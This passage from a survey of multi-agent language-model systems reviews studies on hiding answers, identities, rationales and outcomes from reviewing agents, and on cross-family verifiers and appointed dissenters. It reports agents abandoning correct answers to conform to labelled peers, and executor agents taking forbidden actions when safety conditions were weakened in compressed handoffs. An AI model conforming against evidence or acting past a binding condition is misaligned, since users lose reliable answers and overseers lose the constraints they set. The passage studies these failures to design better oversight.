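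Hiding the candidates helps little if the solver would make the same mistake anyway. Shen and Yao replaced the three outside models with three fresh runs of Qwen3-8B, which also saw no candidates. Accuracy on the disagreements fell from 56% to 51% on MuSR, from 55% to 25% on MuSiQue and from 54% to 19% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another test that requires combining facts. They attribute the fall to shared errors, but some of it may reflect the strength of the outside models, since one has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B.

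Their theory explains when a vote among solvers will fail. Let p be the solvers' average accuracy and κ the share of their wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The lead of the right answer over its strongest rival, which they call the truth margin, is

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

If solvers are right 40% of the time and half of the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer's margin over that wrong answer is Δ = 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, and adding more votes makes the right answer more likely to win. If 80% of the wrong votes go to the same answer, Δ is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, and adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Showing solvers a candidate answer moves votes toward it, which raises Δ if the candidate is right and lowers Δ if it is wrong.

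So whether to hide a candidate depends on how often it is right, as in the break-even condition for a single handoff. Shen and Yao's system hides candidates in the cases where they are unreliable. On the MuSR disagreements, Qwen3-8B's final answer was right in only 16 of 43 cases (37%), compared with 60% on the whole test. The results therefore support hiding an answer when there is already some other reason to doubt it, but they don't establish that hiding every answer would help.

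### Hiding the author

A weaker form of masking removes only the name of the agent that gave an answer, leaving the answer and its reasons visible. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate*, using debates among five copies of a model. Each agent read its own previous answer and one peer's. The ordinary prompt labelled the first as the agent's own most recent opinion and the second as another agent's. The anonymised prompt labelled both as opinions from agents and listed them in random order.

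Choi and colleagues looked at the cases where the two answers differed. Conformity is the share of these in which the agent then gave the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeated its own. To separate the effect of the label from the agent's beliefs, they assume that an agent holds a score α for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its score. After reading the two opinions, the agent adds a weight w(self) to the score of its own last answer and w(peer) to the score of its peer's. The gap between conformity and obstinacy is then

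conformity − obstinacy = [α(peer's answer) − α(own answer) + w(peer) − w(self)] / total score

The first difference is about belief and the second is about identity. Without labels, the agent should have no basis for using different weights, so the second difference should vanish. Choi and colleagues therefore define the Identity Bias Coefficient as the gap with labels minus the gap without them. A positive coefficient means that labels push the agent toward its peer. These are the results for medical exam questions:

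| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels | Identity Bias Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.200 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.015 |

When labels showed which answer was its own, Qwen2.5-32B took its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, it took its peer's answer in 51% and kept its own in 49%. Across five models and four tests, the coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which kept its own answers more often when they were labeled.

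A gap near zero without labels shows that the label had an effect, but not that agents without labels judge the arguments on their merits. The agents are copies, so an agent that cannot tell which answer is its own should choose its own about as often as its peer's, however badly it chooses. Tossing a coin would also give a gap of zero. Part of the coefficient may also come from position, because the ordinary prompt always put the agent's own answer first and the peer's last.

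Choi and colleagues compared accuracy with and without anonymisation in three models and found it "largely unchanged". They offer a proof that this is expected if every agent is a copy drawing its answers from the same distribution. A peer's answer is then as likely to be right as the agent's own, so shifting weight between the two does not change accuracy on average. This is the equal-reliability case of the break-even calculation, and it also assumes that the agent is no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

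That further assumption may be too pessimistic. On the medical questions, anonymisation made Qwen2.5-32B 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a peer's right one. These percentages are relative to different starting rates, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a net gain. But they suggest that the model could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent when the labels were gone. Cases where exactly one of two copies is right may still be too rare for this to change overall accuracy much.

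One of their examples shows how the label can change an agent's answer. A seven-month-old has persistent diarrhoea after an intestinal infection, and the right answer is a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. A Llama agent had chosen this answer. Its peer's reasoning also pointed to trouble digesting milk sugar, but the peer gave the letter for fructose intolerance. In the labelled debate, the Llama agent reached the right answer again, then mentioned the other agent's opinion and switched to the wrong letter. In the anonymised debate, it compared the two explanations and kept its answer.

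Hiding who wrote an answer could discard useful information if some agents know more than others. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles. Anonymisation reduced conformity to the agent playing a doctor from 52% to 35%, and to a generic assistant from 64% to 43%, a fall of about a third in each case. But both agents were roughly 80% accurate when working alone, so the doctor had no extra expertise for anonymisation to hide. A more informative test would give the patient's file to one agent and not the other.

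Removing a name also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because an agent may still respond to the familiar style of its own text. This could explain the results of *Verification Mirage*. It might also explain why Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own answers in the anonymised debate, though that could also be chance.

### Rationales that give the answer away

In the Taiwanese recall study, passing on the rationale without the answer kept most of the message's influence. If the analyst writes that income grew by a fifth last year and that nothing suggests a slowdown, the reader can easily infer the "20%" deleted from the end of the message.

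Before relying on this kind of masking, a designer could test it by giving the rationale, with the answer deleted, to a model that has not seen the evidence and asking it to guess the answer. If the model usually guesses correctly, the rationale still reveals the answer. The designer could then pass on only the items that the upstream agent found in the evidence, such as the income figures and their page numbers, without the argument that connects them. Even then, the extractor's list would have left out the warehouse.

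Shen and Yao instead kept both candidate answers and shortened the rationales, to weaken their reviewers' strong preference for the answer that came after more reasoning. They used Qwen3-8B to summarise the reasoning behind both candidates with the same structure and about the same length.

| | MuSR, full reasoning | MuSR, summaries | MMLU-Pro, full reasoning | MMLU-Pro, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
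| Reviewers picked the later answer | 93.0% | 69.8% | 91.8% | 61.7% |
| Reviewers picked the right answer, when exactly one was right | 47.1% | 50.0% | 73.2% | 65.0% |

The preference fell by 23 and 30 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 3 points on MuSR and fell by 8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. On MMLU-Pro the later answer was correct in about 63% of the cases with one right candidate, so a reviewer that preferred it was often right. The summaries may also have removed details that the reviewers needed to check the reasoning. There were only about 34 and 41 cases with one right candidate, so the changes in accuracy come from a few decisions, but the fall in the preference is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

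### Hiding wrong messages from a debate

In a group, the designer can hide some answers and show the rest. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, proposed doing this between the rounds of a debate. They call the answers from the previous round memories, and their argument starts from an assumption about how wrong memories affect an agent. If N of the answers it reads are wrong, its probability of answering correctly is

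exp(−αN)

where a smaller α means a more robust agent. With α = 0.5, for example, the agent is right 61% of the time after reading one wrong answer, 37% after two and 22% after three.

One can use this to work out whether a round of debate helps. Suppose that n agents first answer independently and each is right with probability p. Averaging over the possible numbers of wrong answers, an agent's expected accuracy in the second round is

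(p + (1 − p)exp(−α))ⁿ

For three agents that are each right 80% of the time, this gives an accuracy of 85% if α is 0.3 and 78% if α is 0.5, so debate helps the more robust agents and harms the less robust ones. Tian and colleagues conclude that removing wrong answers always improves a debate, but adding agents helps only if the problem is easy enough.

The first conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The formula counts only wrong answers, so hiding a right answer never lowers an agent's accuracy. Under this formula, an agent that reads no wrong answers is certain to be right, even if the designer has hidden every message. But that agent is working alone, so its accuracy should be p. A more realistic formula would start from the agent's solo accuracy and let right answers raise it.

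Since nobody knows which answers are wrong, the method needs a way to guess. Tian and colleagues tried two:

- In subjective masking, the model reads every answer from the previous round and marks it "yes", "no" or "not sure". The system hides the answers marked "no", and treats "not sure" as either a yes or a no depending on how strict the designer wants to be.
- In objective masking, the system keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity and hides the rest. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, so low perplexity suggests that the model was confident when it wrote the answer.

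Each debate had three agents and two rounds, for six answers per question. The comparisons were an ordinary debate, in which agents read all the answers, and a majority vote among six answers that the model wrote independently. Here is the accuracy for 11 combinations of test and model. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are mathematics tests, listed from easiest to hardest.

| Test and model | Independent vote | Ordinary debate | Subjective masking | Objective masking |
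|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| GSM8K, QwQ-32B | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 44.4% | 38.6% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 43.0% | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.4% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
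| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 32.2% | 31.2% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2024, QwQ-32B | 80.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Tian and colleagues report that masking beats ordinary debate in most cases, but most of the differences are small. Outside AIME, results typically varied by 2 to 5 points between runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The largest reported gain was with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, where objective masking raised accuracy by 9 points to 80.2%, still below the 82.0% scored by an independent vote.

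As in that last comparison, masking tended to help most where ordinary debate had done worse than a vote, and even there it recovered only part of the loss. The vote beat ordinary debate in 8 of the 11 rows, usually using about half as many tokens or fewer. The other three rows were Qwen2.5-7B's three tests, where debate beat the vote. On GSM8K, where debate had helped that model most, both kinds of masking lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points.

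A weakness of subjective masking is that the model must recognise a wrong answer to hide it. Qwen2.5-7B identified all the wrong answers on about 71% of GSM8K questions, 40% of MATH questions and 7% of MMLU-Pro questions. The method therefore works best on the questions where it is least needed. The agents are also copies of one model and share a single mask, so a mask that hides a right answer hides it from every agent.

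Subjective masking usually used 13% to 41% more tokens than ordinary debate, because the model had to assess every answer. Objective masking used about 30% fewer, because the agents had less to read. A designer might therefore adopt objective masking to save money, even if it makes no difference to accuracy.

### Hiding the agent that disagrees

Masked Agent Collaboration, a system for medical questions, uses agreement to decide which agent to hide. Peng, Bao and Yuan (2025), in *MAC*, arranged six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters in layers, where each layer reads what the previous one produced. After each layer, a program measures how similar every pair of outputs is, character by character. It gives each agent a consistency score, equal to its similarity to the agent it resembles least, and masks the agent with the lowest score:

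masked agent = the k with the smallest value of minⱼ S(k, j)

S(k, j) is the similarity between the outputs of agents k and j. The remaining agents then answer again, using the outputs that were kept. In the experiments, Peng and colleagues masked two agents per layer until only one was left to give the final answer.

Because similarity is the same in both directions, the rule as written always ties the two agents that resemble each other least for last place, even if one of them agrees with all the others. Averaging each agent's similarity to all the others would find the outlier more reliably. Comparing characters also mixes differences of opinion with differences of wording, although a fixed output format reduces this problem.

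Peng and colleagues tested masking with and without their method for choosing the six models, using 655 questions from Israel's 2022 licensing exam for medical specialists:

| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Original set of models | 54.35% | 62.60% |
| Models chosen by their method | 65.95% | 72.06% |

Masking added 8 points with the original models and 6 with the chosen ones. They also tried masking agents at random, which scored 61.22%, but their description doesn't make clear which set of models this test used. If it used the original models, random masking did nearly as well as the similarity rule, and most of the benefit came from having fewer agents to read. If it used the chosen models, random masking did worse than no masking, and the rule matters a great deal.

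The masked system's gains over simpler systems depend on the test. It averaged 69.9% over three runs of the licensing exam, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary debate and 65.2% for QwQ-32B, the best of the six models, working alone. On MedQA, a larger set of medical exam questions, the three scores were 79.9%, 79.4% and 78.8%, and these differences are within the variation between runs. On a third test, the published results for the masked system and for GPT-5.1 are identical on all five measures, which suggests a copying error and makes the figures hard to use.

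Whatever its effect on accuracy, Peng and colleagues' rule is the reverse of blind verification, which protects a forensic examiner's independent view from the majority's influence. The rule hides the minority's view from the majority, so an agent that reads only the surviving outputs will see more agreement than there was. Peng and colleagues defend the rule by noting that only the minority was right on 5 of the 655 questions, while only the majority was right on 187. On those figures, hiding the minority does little harm. It could do more in other groups, such as the medical discussions described earlier.

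Accuracy on exam questions is also a poor measure of confidence. After two rounds of hiding the answers of agents that disagree, the remaining agents will look unanimous whether or not they are right, so a doctor who read only the final outputs could not use disagreement as a warning sign. Keeping the hidden answers in a log that the doctor can read but the agents cannot would avoid that problem.

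### Making a list before reading the work

In the accounts example, the analyst's forecast leaves out the warehouse, so a reviewer that starts from the forecast has no reason to ask about it. One remedy is for the reviewer to decide what the work should contain before reading it.

Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, Chain-of-Verification, in 2023. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them and revises the draft. In one version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes. But the questions still come from the draft, so they are more likely to expose a false statement than an omission.

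Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, went further by drawing up the checks without reference to the work being checked. They studied AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the clinical notes. A judge compares the note with a transcript of the consultation and flags mistakes. To test judges, they made 500 pairs of notes, identical except for one error. In most pairs the error was a missing fact, such as an allergy, and in the rest something was added or altered.

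In their simplest pipeline, a model first lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A judge then decides whether each fact is present in the note. They compared this pipeline with the best of eight simpler judges, each of which read the transcript and the note together and scored the note for accuracy and completeness.

The researchers measured how often a method scored the flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. On 131 pairs where the flawed note was missing a fact, the pipeline averaged 0.786 over three runs. The best simple judge scored between 0.531 and 0.649 on the same pairs, but 0.94 when the error was something added or altered. One of the paper's authors, a doctor, examined ten notes on which a three-stage version of the pipeline and the simple judge disagreed, without knowing which method had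 produced which result, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

Another comparison suggests that the pipeline's advantage comes more from how the judge reports its findings than from the blinding. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a list of facts drawn up without sight of the note, but still asked for one overall score, its result rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. They estimate that the list explains about a third of the pipeline's advantage and that giving a separate verdict on each fact explains the rest.

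They also tested a single prompt in which the model lists the facts and then checks them with the note in front of it throughout. Used to flag notes one at a time, as a hospital would use it, this prompt found more omissions than the three-stage pipeline but raised more false alarms:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Facts listed without sight of the note, then checked one by one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
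| Facts listed and checked in one call, with the note in view | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Neither method can be adjusted to match the other's rate of false alarms without becoming much less useful, so we can't tell from the table which one is better at finding omissions. On the paired measure, the single prompt scored 0.669, well below the two-stage pipeline. The methods also differ in the number of calls and in how long the model may reason. An experiment could isolate the effect of blinding by having the same model draw up the list with and without the note in view, then running the same checks on both lists.

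The single prompt and the three-stage pipeline both miss most omissions, and they miss almost all of them when the note mentions the missing fact somewhere else. In one example, the note's conclusion cites a finding that its examination section leaves out. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 notes like this and the pipeline flagged none.

### Judges that do not know the outcome

A judge that knows how a piece of work turned out may let the result influence its opinion of how the work was done. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the judge doesn't know the result. Agents received software with an unfixed bug and had to write a test that would detect it. A program then ran each test once on the faulty software. A useful test should fail there, so this first result roughly indicates whether the agent succeeded.

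The researchers also used a stricter measure that neither the agents nor the judges could see. Each test had to pass on the repaired software, give the same result when that run was repeated, and still fail on the faulty software after an unrelated change. Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty software, but only 208 met the stricter standard.

Judges read the record of each attempt and rated the quality of the work. The main judge, Qwen3-32B, did this under four conditions. In the masked condition, it saw only the record. One of the other conditions added the correct repair, another removed the raw output of the agent's tools, and the third added the result of the first run. Yan and colleagues then measured how well the ratings separated attempts that met the stricter standard from those that did not. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success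 gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The masked judge had an AUC of 0.728. Telling it the result of the first run raised this by 0.103, while neither of the other two changes had a clear effect. On this measure, masking made the judge considerably worse. This is to be expected because the result is evidence. A test that didn't fail on the faulty software could not meet the stricter standard, so a judge that knows the result can immediately rule out 533 of the attempts.

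But whoever runs the system already knows that result, so the judge is useful only for what it adds. Yan and colleagues predicted success from the first result and the cost of the attempt, then added the large masked judge's rating, which raised the AUC by 0.050 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.081). Four smaller judges produced no gain distinguishable from zero. Most of the large judge's gain was also available without a judge, from counts such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run its own test. Once the prediction included these counts, the large judge's rating raised the AUC by only 0.020.

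Masking the result can therefore be worthwhile even when it makes a judge less accurate on its own, because the judge's rating is then closer to independent evidence. If the judge has seen the result and the system combines the two, the same fact may be counted twice. The same problem arises when an investor averages an analyst's forecast with the number from a reviewer that has read it.

The masking in this experiment was also incomplete. Agents could run their tests on the faulty software while they worked, and the record includes the output, so a judge could often infer the first result. Even with the raw output removed, the agent's own account of what happened may reveal the result, as a rationale does.

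### Recording an answer before seeing the other one

The last form of masking is temporary. The downstream agent first answers from the evidence, then sees the upstream answer and may revise its own. This could in principle preserve the independent judgment while still allowing a correction, as sequential unmasking does for forensic examiners.

Debates already work this way, since every agent answers before it reads the others' answers, but committing to an answer does little by itself to stop an agent from abandoning it. In Choi and colleagues' labelled debates, Qwen2.5-32B took its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on the medical questions, even though it could still see its own answer and reasoning. The forensic procedure also limits how the first analysis can be changed and keeps a record of any changes. In an ordinary debate, the revised answer replaces the first one, and only revised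 answers count in the final vote.

Keeping each agent's first and revised answers would show whether the second look helped. An experiment could count the votes before the agents read one another's answers and again afterwards. Tian and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their independent vote used six first answers and the debate's final vote used three revised ones, so the two votes differ in size as well as in exposure to peers.

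For chains, where answers travel only one way, the recall study comes closest to comparing masked and unmasked handoffs on the same cases, because it recorded the stance each agent took on its own. But its questions have no right answers, so the comparison can show whether masking reduces influence but not whether it improves accuracy.

A test of accuracy would need a chain in which every agent has the evidence and every question has a known answer. Researchers could run the same questions with the handoff visible, with it hidden, and with it revealed only after each agent had recorded an answer. Agents in the first two conditions should also answer twice, to control for reconsidering. In the accounts example, the third condition would show how often a reviewer that had found the warehouse and written down 5% kept that forecast after reading the analyst's 20%.

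## What hiding the answer costs, and remedies that leave it visible

Hiding the analyst's forecast from the reviewer has four drawbacks. The reviewer can no longer use a correct forecast to fix its own mistakes, and it loses any useful facts in the analyst's message. It also has to repeat the analyst's work, and somebody then has to choose between the two forecasts.

### Lost corrections and lost information

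Hiding the earlier answer can prevent many corrections. In Brown and colleagues' study, judges abandoned a third to two thirds of their wrong verdicts after reading the expert's note. Even a guard instruction eliminated more than half of Sonnet 4.6's helpful changes of verdict.

In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) tested what else agents lose when parts of each other's messages are hidden. They ran 4,133 questions in mathematics, code and general question answering through five arrangements of three agents, including sequences, a debate and groups that vote. All the agents used one of two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled every passage as an answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to another agent's work, or a statement that the answer had not changed. Chun and Ahmed then reran the questions, each time blanking out all passages of one kind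 before other agents read them.

Masking answers raised average accuracy for both models in all three subjects, by 0.3 to 8.4 percentage points. Masking reasoning turned 5.7% of tasks from solved to failed, more than it turned from failed to solved. These results favour hiding the answer and keeping the rationale, although a rationale often reveals the answer. But some of the published figures can't be right. For example, one reported gain from masking "unchanged" statements is 70 points on a baseline of 35%, which would put accuracy above 100%. This is a reason to be cautious about the smaller effects too.

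Chun and Ahmed then required every agent to include reasoning and a check of its answer, and every agent after the first to refer to earlier work. The system returned incomplete messages for revision up to three times. The headline result, recovery of up to 86.2% of failed cases, comes from tasks that the agents had solved before the researchers masked part of their messages. Removing the mask alone should recover most of those. Among tasks that had failed both with and without the mask, recovery averaged 4% to 30%, depending on the model and subject, and some of that may come from the extra attempts.

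A message can also keep a fact but understate its importance. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which a required condition hadn't been met. In one, an agent had to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but company policy required a security review first, and none had happened. A reviewer with the full record identified the problem, another model call wrote the handoff, and an executor that could see the handoff but not the policy chose what to do. One handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the executor asked to send the summary.

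When the handoff stated the condition directly, executors never took a forbidden action. Several simulated rounds of compression weakened or lost the condition in 97.2% of cases, and executors took a forbidden action in 31.9%. Handoffs that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened the condition less often (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions about twice as often (60.8%).

The researchers took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and restored four items: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to zero. When they restored everything except the instruction to stop, 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action, but omitting any one of the other items led to none. This result partly follows from the setup, because the executor's policy was to obey an explicit block and treat a caveat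 as optional. Still, it suggests that anyone who shortens or masks a handoff should put binding conditions in a separate field that no agent summarises. The extractor could use such a field to require a check for one-off sales before anyone uses the income figure.

Hiding whole messages is riskier when each agent has facts that no other agent can supply, as in Anthropic's hidden-profile test.

### Repeated work and the choice between answers

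Telling a judge to ignore an earlier verdict adds few tokens. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that their warning raised the average GPT-4.1 judgment from 515 to 546 tokens, or 6.2%, and that chain-of-thought raised it by 17.7%. A blind second solution requires solving the problem again, so the reviewer has to work through all the accounts. It need not take longer, because a blind reviewer can work at the same time as the analyst, whereas a reviewer that reads the forecast has to wait for it. A designer can also ask for blind solutions only in doubtful cases, as Shen and Yao did for about 17% of questions.

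The investor then has two forecasts, 20% and 5%. Averaging them gives 12.5%, which neither reading of the accounts supports. Independent answers are useful only if something can pick out the good ones, a problem that *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) calls the selection bottleneck.

Let M be the average quality of the answers, O the average quality of the best answer in each set, and s the skill of the selector, where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always finding the best. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

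Q = sO + (1 − s)M

If the best single model has average quality B, using several models is worthwhile when

s > (B − M)/(O − M)

Suppose three models' answers average 70 points, the best of each three answers averages 85, and the strongest model alone averages 75. The team then outperforms its strongest member only if the selector's skill is greater than 5/15, or one third.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging to policy analysis. Three agents answered separately, and the system combined their answers in different ways. Judges compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement:

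| How the system combined the answers | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; judges pick the best | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus; judges pick the best | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; the agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; Claude Sonnet merges the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

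The original judges had also picked the winners in the first two rows, which probably inflated those scores. With two judges that had not picked the winners, the best method's lead over 0.5 shrank by almost two thirds, but merging the answers still came last. Three copies of Opus cost twice as much as the cheapest team tested and did no better than one copy. The cheapest team, which had Claude Haiku in place of GPT-5.4, won most often with both sets of judges, although Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

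A vote may work better when each question has one short answer, as in Shen and Yao's system. For open-ended work, the selector usually has to read the candidates, and their order, style or authorship can then bias its choice. Masking therefore moves some of the risk of bias from the reviewer to the selector.

### Checks that cannot be blind

Sometimes the reviewer has to see the work because the question is about the work itself. Suppose an agent has written a patch meant to fix a bug in a program. Another agent could fix the same bug without seeing the patch, but two correct patches can look quite different, and a sound second patch would not show that the first was safe to install. Similarly, a new proof of a theorem shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original proof is valid.

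A designer can still withhold what other people think of the work. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested how much such opinions matter by asking eight models whether pieces of code contained a security vulnerability. They used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. The code stayed the same while the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked it either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". These are the changes, in percentage points, when the label was "VULNERABLE" instead of "SAFE":

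| Model | Vulnerable code flagged | Harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 |

In each row the two changes are nearly equal, so the earlier verdict changed how readily the model raised an alarm but didn't help it tell vulnerable code from harmless code. GPT 5.2 moved away from the verdict, which is no better. The status of the code's author had a similar effect on some models. Llama 3.3 flagged both kinds of code about 18 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed the code to a newly hired junior developer instead of a principal security engineer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed.

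Hiding the verdict loses no information in this experiment, because the researchers attached both labels to every piece of code, but a real scanner's verdict would contain some. The researchers also limited the models' explanations to ten words, and longer reasoning might have reduced the verdict's influence.

The author's own assurances are harder to separate from the work, because programmers often write them in comments inside the code. *ALIBI*, a study summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), found that isolating the code from comments nobody could verify worked better than telling the reviewer to distrust them. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a study with 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. Removing all comments would also remove those that explain what the code is supposed to do. A designer could keep these and remove statements such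 as "already checked for overflow". For a proof, the reviewer needs the theorem and every step, but not the author's name, the claim that the proof is complete or an earlier referee's opinion.

### A checker from another model family

When the answer has to stay visible, the designer can at least choose a reviewer that is unlikely to have made the same mistake. Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied this choice in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), using nine tests and 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One model, the solver, answered a question, and another, the verifier, read the answer and judged whether it was correct.

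The researchers measured the verifier's usefulness as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy

One way to measure a verifier's value is by how much accuracy improves when the solver tries again until the verifier accepts an answer, with no limit on attempts. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 22 points. If a verifier more similar to the solver accepts 60% of the wrong answers and still accepts 90% of the right ones, the gain falls to 9 points.

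Among the newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, verification helped most when the solver and verifier came from different families, less when they came from the same family, and very little when a model checked itself. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Part of the explanation may be that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

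The benefit also depends on the task. Gains were high in mathematics and on Sudoku, where a completed puzzle is much easier to check than to solve. They were lower on tests of recall, because checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as supplying it. A checker from another family may lack the same fact, and models from different companies often share errors. Lu and colleagues also count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from one company, as separate families, so their results are better evidence for choosing a dissimilar checker than for choosing one from a different company. A designer can measure the gain for a particular pair with one round of checking. Across 144 pairings, this measured gain predicted the actual improvement from repeated attempts increasingly well as the limit rose from three attempts to ten.

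### Re-deriving the answer before agreeing

A reviewer can also be required to work out the answer again before it agrees. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax* (a different team from the one that studied weakened conditions), tested this with puzzles in which two agents each had half of the information, such as half of a map, and exchanged messages until one proposed a final answer. The collaboration tax is the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of two copies with half each. Across 11 models and 32 tasks, weaker models generally lost more, and losses were largest on map-like puzzles.

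Failed conversations tended to have one or more of four faults. An agent stated something that neither half supported, neither agent asked for a missing fact, nobody combined the two halves, or the receiving agent accepted the answer without recomputing it. The researchers added an instruction against each fault to the prompt, then removed the instructions one at a time:

| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the tax recovered | Margin of error (points) |
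|---|---|---|
| All four | 38.3% | ±14.1 |
| All except combining the halves | 36.3% | ±13.5 |
| All except grounding claims in the information | 27.7% | ±15.1 |
| All except asking the other agent | 18.4% | ±13.4 |
| All except re-deriving the answer | 9.9% | ±13.4 |

Removing the instruction to re-derive the answer reduced recovery the most, from 27.1% to 2.3% on the map-like puzzles. The margins of error are wide, though. No condition used this instruction alone, so it may work only in combination with the others.

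Re-deriving the answer should reduce anchoring because it gives the reviewer its own result to compare with the one it received. But a reviewer that can see the earlier working may copy part of it, as Qwen did with Llama's list of primes in Zhang and Shrestha's example. Showing the reviewer the earlier working only after it has finished its own would prevent this. The puzzles also don't test anchoring directly, because neither agent could have solved them alone.

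### An appointed dissenter

Groups of people sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group seems ready to accept. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an agent in groups answering medical questions. They named it the Catfish Agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank keeps the sardines alive by keeping them moving. The agent looks for weak reasoning and overlooked diagnoses, and its tone is more forceful when the group agrees more quickly and less critically. On harder cases, it also has more freedom to choose its own medical role.

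The researchers tested versions of the system on difficult questions from MedQA, with GPT-4o behind every agent. They also counted silent agreement, in which no agent responds during the discussion, among the cases that the system had classed as intermediate in difficulty:

| Where the dissenter intervened | Accuracy on all questions | Intermediate cases with silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 21 of 34 (61.8%) |
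| With the moderator that makes the final decision | 39% | 17 of 33 (51.5%) |
| In the team discussion | 44% | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| In both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 10 of 43 (23.3%) |
| In both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 (17.1%) |

Accuracy rose by 14 points, but the figures for silence are based on 30 to 43 cases per version, and the number of intermediate cases changed between versions. None of the versions added an ordinary extra agent, so some of the improvement might have come from having another agent in the discussion.

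The choice of questions also favoured dissent. Without the dissenter, the system was wrong 64% of the time, so the dissenter was usually objecting to a wrong answer. If objections corrected 30% of wrong answers and overturned 10% of right ones, a system that starts at 36% accuracy would gain about 16 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% would lose 6. Wang and colleagues do not report these two rates separately, and a designer would need both before adding a dissenter to a system that is usually right. It would be safer to let the dissenter trigger a new check of the evidence than to count its objection as a vote.

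### Labels that point to a source

A handoff could also label each claim according to what supports it. The analyst's message might then read:

- Income was £48 million (accounts, page 3).
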